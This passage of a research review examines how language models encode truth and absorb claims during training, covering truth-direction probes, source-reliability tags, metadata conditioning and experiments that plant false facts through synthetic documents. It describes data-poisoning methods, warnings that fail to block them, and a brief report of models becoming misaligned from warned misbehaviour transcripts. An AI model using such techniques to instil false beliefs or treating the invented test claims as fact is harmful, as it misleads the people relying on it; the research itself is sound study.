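This resembles the two phases only slightly, though Ravfogel and colleagues say that it echoes them. By step 3,000, the model had reached 28% of its final accuracy on facts and already 42% of its final reaction to false context. All three measures then rose together, with no long delay between learning facts and separating true from false. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because a real model is trained on new facts throughout. That is reasonable, but if the phases overlap, the Pythia results would also fit other explanations.

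The researchers found no evidence of the proposed mechanism in Pythia either. The model's truth direction developed gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation created it. They present their small network as one way a truth direction can arise and expect large models to use additional or different mechanisms.

### Whether one direction covers every kind of truth

If models learned a single variable for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. In later research, this worked for some kinds of statement but not others.

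In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified sentences of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified almost all negated sentences, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

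Poulis and colleagues conclude that directions in early layers reflect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative as well as whether it is true. One would also expect this result from a network that compares stored answers with stated ones. In "Paris is not in Australia", "Paris" and "Australia" do not match, so a simple comparison would class the sentence as false unless later layers took account of "not".

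The probes did worse on statements that require several steps, such as sums with three operations or claims about how many of five cities are in Germany. The truth direction for these statements also appeared in later layers. A model has no stored answer to most such problems, so it must calculate one before it can compare the statement with it. Poulis and colleagues find that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts.

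*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison across five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than guessing, with a score of about 0.55, at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the material together did well everywhere, so the model's activity contains a general truth direction that training on one kind of statement doesn't find.

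Part of this failure comes from training after the next-token stage. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 at detecting these changed answers in the base version of the same model, and 0.62 in the chat version. Most research on truth directions uses chat models, so it may underestimate how unified the representation of truth is at the end of next-token training.

A general direction does not necessarily control a model's answers. Ying and colleagues changed the activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Moving this activity along directions specific to one kind of material slightly favoured correct answers on average, while moving it along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones. Ravfogel and colleagues improved Llama's answers using a direction that came from a single type of fact, so the two results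 are compatible.

### Style, context and majority opinion

A probe might succeed because true statements are worded more like the training text than false ones are. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by rewriting statements without changing the knowledge needed to judge them. They added typing errors, translated sentences into French and Spanish, inserted negations and rearranged clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also measured how improbable each version was under the model.

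The probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the statements became less like the training text. This happened in every model family and on every dataset tested, even on questions the model answered correctly. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so using an old probe on unfamiliar material cannot fully explain the decline.

This means that the truth signal itself depends on familiar wording. The probes were not detecting style instead of truth, because the true and false statements in each test had the same alterations. A model that compares statements with stored answers would have this weakness if it failed to retrieve the answer when the subject was oddly worded. Haller and colleagues also found that a topic's share of the training data did not explain how well its truth signal survived rewording, so more text about a subject may not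 solve the problem.

Context also affects the signal. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that models use relevant context when representing how likely a sentence is to be true, but that irrelevant context also has a sizeable effect. In conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when a probe was fitted to the model's first answer and then left unchanged, its output moved with the answer the model kept after the user's reply. In such cases, the probe may track the model's current answer more than a fixed record of the facts.

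Yet a model can say false things in character with little change in what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested statements that were widely believed in a historical figure's time, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play such figures moved these statements only 5% of the way from the average score of false statements to that of true ones. Some kinds of fine-tuning have a larger effect. Emergent misalignment training moved false statements about historical atrocities 28% of the way.

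The researchers caution that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether it is true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that models encode as agreement with most of the training examples. The results on fiction fit this description. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is on the same side of the boundary as real facts, presumably because nearly everyone who writes about Frodo agrees that he did. The result would also be the same if models represented truth within a story in the same way as truth about the world.

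Ordinary facts can't show whether a probe tracks truth or majority opinion, because the true answer is usually also the most common one. Popular misconceptions are more useful. Haller and colleagues found that probes could separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, but they had trained the probes on TruthfulQA itself, so the probes could have learned features of that question set. A stricter test would train a probe on undisputed facts in a base model, then apply it to misconceptions whose true and false versions researchers had counted in the training text. A probe that tracked majority opinion would score the claim that people use only 10% of their brains higher than its correction if the myth appeared more often in that text.

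## Whether models learn to trust reliable sources during training

A model that can tell accurate text from inaccurate text might use that ability during training. If a source's earlier statements were consistent with the rest of the training text, the model might learn more from that source's next statement than from an equally frequent statement by another source. This would be a strong form of implicit source weighting, because the source would affect the model's answers even to questions that don't mention it. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, every question named its source, so the network only had to imitate that source.

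Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the stronger effect, which they call implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. It is implicit here because they used ordinary next-token prediction, with nothing in the training method designed to produce it.

### Two random tags

The researchers chose 4,000 well-known people from a database and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Separate documents, called definitions, linked each alias to a person. Every definition contained a tag, another random string that represented a source.

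In the first of two training stages, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model received definitions together with questions and answers. One definition consisted of the reliable tag, the alias "xyz" and the name "Cleopatra". Other documents paired a question about what xyz did with the answer "Queen". All the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, so a model that had linked the alias to her could predict them better. A definition with the unreliable tag linked the alias "abc" to Socrates, but the answers about abc described someone else, who had lived in the UK. The definitions were correct for all 1,000 people with the reliable tag and wrong for all 1,000 with the unreliable tag.

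The second stage contained only definitions, all for new people and new aliases. For example, a definition with the reliable tag might link "bgn" to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag might link "qwe" to Curie. Each tag introduced 320 people, and the model went through the definitions ten times. The researchers then asked the model what bgn and qwe did for a living. They counted "scientist" as correct for both, so for either tag, the score measured how much the model relied on the definition.

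The model scored higher on people introduced by the reliable tag. The paper describes the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. Because the tags were meaningless strings, a consistent difference between them must have come from the first stage.

This preference came from the way the model extended what it had memorised to new questions. The definitions appeared equally often under both tags, so frequency cannot explain the result. The second stage did not reward the model for the difference either, because it contained no questions and the model memorised the definitions equally well under both tags.

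The experiment does not show what happens when sources contradict each other about the same person, because each alias had only one definition in the second stage. A reliable source might have a larger advantage in a direct conflict, or the model might split its answers almost evenly because the difference in learning is so small.

### Where the effect appears

The effect was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because recognising that the answers about abc do not fit Socrates requires some knowledge of history. They also found the effect in the larger versions of GPT-Neo and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Results were less clear for T5-3B, which has a different architecture. In two-stage training, it showed no effect on a second set of questions, about films, books and other creative works, whereas Pythia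 did.

A network can learn to favour reliable sources without knowledge from earlier training. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on aliases for numbers from 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The network again relied more on new definitions with the reliable tag, though the effect was weak. When the researchers increased the number of training questions per alias, the network answered nearly all the test questions correctly and the definitions stopped making a difference. A source's record may therefore matter most when there is little other evidence about a claim.

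An image classifier showed the effect too. Here the aliases were grids of handwritten digits, and a pattern at the top of the image served as the tag. The effect required at least 50 aliases and grew with more.

On questions that asked for the name of the person behind an alias, the effect appeared only when the definition put the name last. When the name came first, the model performed very poorly under either tag. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

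Putting the tag last, in the order alias, name, tag, also removed the effect on the naming test, although a weak effect remained on the ordinary questions. One likely reason is that a model predicting the next token cannot use a tag it has not yet reached. If the same is true of web pages, naming a source at the top of a page would influence what the model learns more than naming it at the bottom.

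### Results that complicate the picture

The model also absorbed some information from the unreliable source. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on questions about people with false definitions than on questions about people with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it probably linked the alias to the name simply because the two appeared side by side. Ignoring those definitions would have helped it answer the training questions, but after 20 passes through the data it still had not learned to ignore them completely.

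In the second stage, the researchers also added a third tag that the model had never seen, so the tag had no record of being right or wrong. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, which they could not explain. The reliable tag still did better than the unreliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

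They also varied how consistently each tag marked true or false definitions. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers about that alias. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag wrong 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than whether the individual definition fitted the answers. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones.

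In that case, the source's record outweighed the evidence from the five answers the model had seen about each person, which contradicted the false definitions. A model can therefore learn the occasional errors of a usually correct source more readily than the occasional truths of a usually wrong one. The experiment did not test whether a source's record in one subject would also lend weight to its claims in another, because all the definitions made the same kind of claim.

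### Two proposed mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first explanation is gradient alignment, which relies on the same reinforcement between training examples as Chatterjee's account of early learning. Here the examples are a definition and the questions about the same alias. A small training step on the definition changes the loss on a question by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

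where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $g_d$ and $g_q$ are the gradients for the definition and the question. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the loss on the question falls, even though the question is not in the training text.

The researchers measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. Gradients for a definition and its questions were more closely aligned under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. The distance between the gradients did not show the same pattern, probably because the gradients under the reliable tag were also larger.

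This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show why the gradients became aligned. One theory is that training on small batches favours parameter settings where different batches produce gradients that point in similar directions. If so, the effect should weaken with larger batches, and it did. It practically disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the data. But the models trained on large batches also did worse on every type of question, so the loss of the effect could have been part of this general decline.

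Under the other explanation, selective retrieval, the model might store definitions from the two sources in slightly different ways during the first stage and learn to retrieve only the useful ones when answering questions. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in the places it already retrieves answers from.

To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict an alias's tag from the model's internal activity as it processed a question. With the usual word order, the probes did no better than chance, and they also could not detect whether the alias had a definition. The model therefore probably does not retrieve which source defined an alias and then use or ignore the definition accordingly. The result is also evidence against the model searching only where it stores reliable definitions and retrieving noise when nothing is there, because a probe should have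 been able to detect the noise. The probes succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name, so the mechanism may depend on how the definition is presented.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as abduction, which means reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. Here, the answers in the first stage are the evidence and the source's reliability is the hypothesis. The paper credits Berglund and colleagues (2023) and Krasheninnikov and colleagues with showing that models absorb more from reliable sources. Abduction is a good description of what the model achieves, but the failed probes suggest that the model does not repeat the inference each time it answers.

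### Junk data and a marker for useful text

Marking the source of a text can also help when no source makes false statements. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store when most of its training text is useless. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and estimated how many bits of this information each model had stored.

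Models trained only on useful biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens, and trained for longer so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The junk was biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom came up so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

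With junk in the training data, the model stored as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge it had stored without junk. More repetition recovered much of the loss, as did a special token at the start of each useful biography. The table compares each result with the amount stored after 100 appearances without junk.

| Rest of the training text | Marker on useful text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored (%) |
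|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100 |
| Junk | No | 100 | 5 |
| Junk | No | 300 | 33 |
| Junk | No | 600 | 67 |
| Junk | No | 1,000 | 77 |
| Junk | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Junk | Yes | 300 | 100 |
| Highly repetitive text | No | 100 | 100 |

The figures for 300 or more appearances understate the damage because they are all compared with a baseline of 100 appearances. Without junk, a model that had seen each fact 1,000 times would have stored about twice as much as the baseline, so the 77% in the table is closer to 40% of what the model could have stored.

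For a model with 100 million parameters, these ratios would mean about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the marker. All three models would have seen each useful fact 100 times. The number of pages containing a fact would therefore not predict how well a model learns it, because the rest of the text and any sign of the source also matter. This is hard to reconcile with a frequency view based only on the number of pages per fact.

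The marker had no meaning at the start of training. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to adding "wikipedia.org" to every paragraph of Wikipedia, and conclude that a model can discover by itself which websites are rich in knowledge. Marking all the junk with its own token worked as well, so the benefit came from the model's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. They note that marking junk would be less practical on the web, where it comes from many sites.

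In this experiment, text counted as useful if its facts were repeated. When the junk text instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned them. A program had invented both the junk and the useful biographies, so neither set was truer, and they described different people, so they did not contradict each other. The experiment therefore shows that a mark can direct learning towards repeated information, but not that it helps a model choose between conflicting claims.

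### Putting web addresses in the training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, starts each document with its website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits the domain names so that the model also works without them. The loss covers only the document text, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain names.

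A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model with standard training scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues also found improvements at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three collections of web text. They trained only one model for each condition, though they report checks suggesting chance variation was small.

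The score on TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that domain names make a model more truthful. The test has only a few hundred questions, so a difference of about three points could easily be chance, and longer standard training without domain names raised the score to 37.8%.

The models learned what kind of text to predict for particular websites. When the researchers put www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, in front of questions that required common sense, the 1.6-billion-parameter model answered 60.9% correctly. It scored 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. Next-token training rewards this sensitivity to context. The model predicts different answers for different sites, but these scores don't show whether it learned more from the better site.

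Replacing every domain name with a random string worked as well as using the real names, with an average of 56.7%. Labelling each document with a two- or three-word topic written by another model gave 56.6%. The labels therefore seem to help by grouping related documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose. But it may also organise the text better without learning which groups are good. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be implicit source weighting.

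Attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Adding full web addresses to the training text helped, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. With those examples, the average score on nine tests was 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard training. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. MeCo's schedule, which ends with ordinary text, gave no improvement. The researchers list differences in data, models and test software as possible reasons.

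They also labelled documents with a quality score, the most direct way to signal which documents should count for more, but this did not help. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, later found that these scores, which had only three levels, were too coarse. Quality scores with at least ten times as many levels did improve the results. The table gives average results on the same nine tests, with five examples in the prompt.

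| Label before each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, unlimited categories | 47.3 |
| The same five blank tokens every time | 47.1 |

The improvement from blank tokens is the most surprising result, since these tokens are identical for every document and reveal nothing about it. It suggests that the model can infer something about quality by itself. The model attended less to one of the five tokens in high-quality documents than in low- and medium-quality ones, while its attention didn't differ as clearly between topics. But the improvement is only 0.4 points, and the researchers say they still don't clearly understand why labels help at all. Combining a web address with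 the finer quality score sped up early learning but brought no lasting advantage.

Labels in training texts can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages. A program generated each text from one of 32 grammars, and half of the training texts had labels giving all or part of the grammar. The researchers gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

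After only five symbols, a model trained without labels continued the text correctly 81% of the time. The figure was 7% for a model trained with labels that specified three of the five choices that define a grammar, and 0% for one whose labels specified all five. After 25 symbols, the scores were 82%, 88% and 83% respectively. The models trained with labels apparently relied on them and learned less about identifying a grammar from a short passage. This may explain why web addresses helped in tests with five examples but not in tests with none, because the examples give the model more text from which to infer the kind of document.

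### When the useful source is wrong

In all these experiments, training rewards the model for relying on text that helps it predict other text. In the experiment with tags, the reliable source was the one whose definitions fitted the questions and answers. If the answers had been false but consistent with the unreliable tag's definitions, the same training would have favoured that tag. Apart from how well a source helps it predict other text, the model has only what it learned from earlier text to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

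This standard works well on subjects where accurate sources agree and mistakes vary, because an inaccurate source then helps predict little other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like theirs could lead models to believe what is true, and that developers might use it against misinformation by marking sources they know to be reliable.

They also warn that common misconceptions and conspiracy theories could poison a model if enough other text seems to support them. The scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues traced across millions of documents shows how this might happen. An official article helps to predict much other text when so many pages contain text copied from it, while an accurate report in a banned newspaper may help to predict almost none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the effect of the tags carries over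 to real training text. If it does, a model trained mainly on such pages would learn more from the next official article than from the next accurate report.

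## Whether style, repetition and warnings change what a model believes

The tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used were random strings that meant nothing outside the experiment. Readers can judge the reliability of real documents from signs such as careful prose, a named expert or a notice that the story is invented. Researchers have tested several of these signs on models with up to 397 billion parameters. Models slightly favour a claim written in formal prose over a rival claim, but a warning that a claim is false often hardly affects whether they believe it.

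### Biographies that contradict each other

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and two conflicting sets of facts about each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Five biographies of each person presented the first set in one style, and five presented the second set in another. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style biography, but in a novel-style one, which begins "Once upon a time", she was born in Paris in 1803.

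The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these texts for five passes. They then compared the probabilities it gave to two short, plain statements, one for each version of a fact. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the higher probability to the version from the first-named style. The last column shows the same percentage for statements worded like a novel.

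| Styles compared | Birth dates | All five facts | All five facts, novel-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 80.1 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Newspaper against social media | 77.6 | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Scientific report against novel | 75.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Scientific report against social media | 76.0 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Social media against novel | 52.9 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
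| Correct against poor spelling | 74.5 | 59.5 | – |

Each fact had only one rival, so a model that matched frequencies would score about 50%, and the flaw Krestnikov found in pair accuracy does not arise. Models favoured versions written in formal styles over those in informal ones, although both versions were equally common and the test statements did not name a source. This is implicit source weighting, which the strict frequency view rules out. It isn't a preference for truth, because both versions were invented.

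The scores measure how often one version beat the other, not by how much. Birth dates account for a large part of the effect. Without them, newspapers beat novels 59.9% of the time, and correct spelling beat poor spelling 55.7% of the time. The wording of the test also affects the results for individual types of fact. With novel-style statements, the newspapers' score against novels fell from 80.1% to 57.0% on birth dates but rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on subjects of study. The overall averages hardly changed, so a match in style between the test and the source can't explain the general preference.

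Other models had the same preference to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, and two Chinese models trained on translated biographies did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. The preference grew with model size in the Pythia family.

### Why formal prose has an advantage

Formal prose may be easier to learn from, because novels surround each fact with more decorative language. Llama 2 did learn faster from newspaper and scientific styles when no biographies contradicted each other. But Li and colleagues propose that the model's preference for these styles comes from earlier training. Newspapers and scientific reports probably agreed with the rest of the training text more often than novels and social media posts did, so the model may have learned to absorb more from text that looks like them.

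To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper, which the model had no reason to prefer over the others. The newspapers belonged to two groups, A and B, whose versions of the facts always conflicted. For some people, the training text also contained neutral biographies that supported one version or the other. For the rest, it contained only one biography from each group.

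When the neutral biographies supported A and B equally, the model showed almost no preference. When most of them supported A, the model also preferred A's version for people with no supporting text. The same happened when the sources were distinguished only by whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. Unlike in the experiments with random tags, the sources here contradicted each other directly, and the model tended to favour the one with the better record.

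The original preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when neutral text supported both styles equally, and it reversed when neutral text supported the novels nine times as often as the newspapers. This is hard to explain if novels are merely harder to learn from. It also shows that the preference depends on agreement with the majority, not on accuracy.

Li and colleagues did not vary the original training text, which would have been too expensive. Their results therefore show that a record of agreement can create a preference, but don't establish that this is how the preference for formal prose arose.

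### Planting a false fact

In those experiments, two versions of each fact competed. Other research examines what a model learns when thousands of new documents all support the same false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model expanded this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had already had assistant training, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

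They say that a model believes a claim if it has internalised it, and they test this partly with questions that don't mention the claim. After the training on cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

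The researchers planted 24 false facts in this way, one at a time. Most of them influenced the model's answers to indirect questions and survived the challenges. In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, longer reasoning had almost no effect on six planted facts. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Similarly, linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted facts as true, except the most absurd ones. A stricter set of probes, trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model, identified most of the false claims. They missed all the claims about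 events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then.

A claim is therefore easier to plant when it fits what a model already knows. Before planting each fact, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. On most measures of how well the planting worked, this probability explained about 60% of the variation. The result partly supports Kelly's argument that a falsehood has to fit with everything else. But a model's prior knowledge comes only from its earlier training text, and a plausible falsehood is easy to plant. The same test would also predict that a surprising truth is hard to plant.

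### Repetition, variety and famous names

Models typically began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Adding documents increased belief most for absurd claims. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. But for one absurd claim, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones reduced belief from 80% to 50%, with the same amount of training.

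Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of different instructions used to generate them. With little variety, the model still repeated the false claim when asked directly, but used it much less when reasoning about related matters. A model may therefore learn to rely on a claim that appears in many forms, but only to repeat one that appears in a thousand copies of the same press release. The scripted Chinese news that spread across millions of web pages could have had either effect, depending on how much people rewrote it.

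How credible a claim's sources looked made no measurable difference to how well the documents planted it. The researchers compared documents that named only well-known, credible people and institutions, documents that used believable fictional names, and documents stripped of affiliations and other marks of credibility. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Consistency between the documents and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism, and even obvious placeholders in place of names did little harm.

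The gap between how often models repeat a claim and how often they act on it can be much larger than in these experiments. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the training raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on matched true documents.

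They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer reproduced the posts' inflated number of arrests. Misleading wording produced this claim even when the number in the training text stayed at 24, so correcting a figure may not remove the false impression.

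How strongly a model appears to believe a claim depends on the test. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the main weakness of this research is how it measures belief. Answers to direct questions alone are weak evidence of whether a model has internalised a claim.

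### Documents that warn against themselves

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice identified the false parts. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them instilled belief in the plausible claims about as well as training on documents without notices, and the notices weakened belief only in the absurd claims.

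Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *Negation Neglect*, their name for it. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end saying that the claim was false and that nobody should believe it. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, and asked it 50 questions of four kinds. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

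| What the model received | Belief in the claim (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on the story without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on the story with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on the story with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9 |
| The story with warnings in a prompt, without training | 15.3 |

The warnings reduced the effect of training by about 4%. Adding reminders immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim left belief at a similar level. Stating the true facts, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief more, but the remaining belief was highest for the more plausible claims.

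Four alternatives to a plain denial also failed to prevent belief in a smaller Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Belief rose from 12% to more than 97% in every case, including when the documents described the story as fiction. A statement that the claim had only a 3% chance of being true did not prevent belief either.

Putting the denial into the claim itself did work. The researchers wrote new documents that naturally described two of the claims as myths, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was then 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. After training on many statements that Holloway was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open answers but still tended to write "dentist" in fill-in-the-blank questions. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

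If the same thing happens in ordinary training, the layout of a fact-check could affect what a model learns from it. The model might come to believe a false story if the article reproduces it in full under the heading "False", but would learn the correction if the article contradicts each claim in the same sentence that states it.

In an informal follow-up on an internet forum, one experimenter reported that naming a known fiction author as the source, or quoting an expert's denial, reduced the model's belief much more than a plain notice did. The test used only one claim, and when a reader objected that the model might have learned to disbelieve it, the experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing largely explained the result. The result is therefore weak evidence that models respond to more natural warnings.

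The effect also extends to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning that models should not respond this way. The model became misaligned at a rate comparable to that of a model trained on the same conversations without the warnings. Not every model they tested showed this effect.

### The same text in a prompt

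The gap between 15.3% in a prompt and 88.6% after training shows that a model can understand a warning without applying it to what it learns. When the text is in the prompt, both the warning and the story are available as the model answers. After training, only the parameter changes that came from predicting the story's words remain.

Sources also have more influence in a prompt than in training documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting information prefer sources presumed to be more credible, although repeating a claim can reverse this preference. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that seven of eight models changed between 45% and 88% of their initially correct answers when verified sources endorsed false ones. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found no effect when they changed the names in their training documents.

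Models can at least use a warning when it is in the prompt, but they do not handle reliability well there either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested hints attributed to a predictor with a stated accuracy. Two models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have counted against that answer. They also moved further towards it when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

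A model gives up a belief more easily when it comes only from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues wrote persuasive prompts presenting their false facts as true. The model used these facts in practical tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents presenting the same facts as true usually kept them when challenged.

### Why the warnings fail

The training loss may be part of the reason. Suppose a model gives the name "Sheeran" a probability of 0.001 at the point where a document names the winner of the race, which produces a loss of 6.9 nats. The name remains improbable even if a notice says the document is false, because the notice does not specify which false story will follow. The model can reduce the loss to about 0.1 nats by learning to give the name a probability of 0.9, and it must store the link between Sheeran and the race to do so. Training therefore strengthens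 that link whether or not the document carries a warning.

On this account, the model should learn much less if the prompt already contains the claim, because it can then predict the story by copying. Mayne and colleagues ran a short experiment, not included in their paper, in which they put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. This kept the model from believing the claim, even though it still trained on the entire document.

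In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact, and excluded the tag from the loss. At their chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the model acted on a false fact only when the tag contained it. At two and four times that rate, it also came to believe the facts without the tag, even though it could copy them from the tag during training.

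The same reasoning may explain an exception that Slocum and colleagues found. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction listing the false facts and telling it to pretend they were true. When later tested without the instruction, the model showed no belief in them. The researchers suggest that the training affected a role the model was playing and did not change its usual truthful character, as the persona view would predict. But the instruction also contained the facts, so the model had less need to store them, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

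A model could store a link between Sheeran and the race without believing the story, by remembering it as a well-known hoax. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can do this, for example with the false claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents full of warnings and on answers to 150 questions. The answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still rejecting the claim.

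The loss of the model that disbelieved the story fell from 2.00 to 1.12 on new documents of the same kind, the same loss as in a model that believed it. The training objective therefore did not favour belief over disbelief. But when the researchers removed the 150 answers and continued training on the documents, belief rose quickly. It rose most for the most plausible of the claims they tested. They conclude that models have an inductive bias, a tendency of the learner itself, towards representing such claims as true, but they have not explained where the bias comes from.

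### Whether ordinary training works the same way

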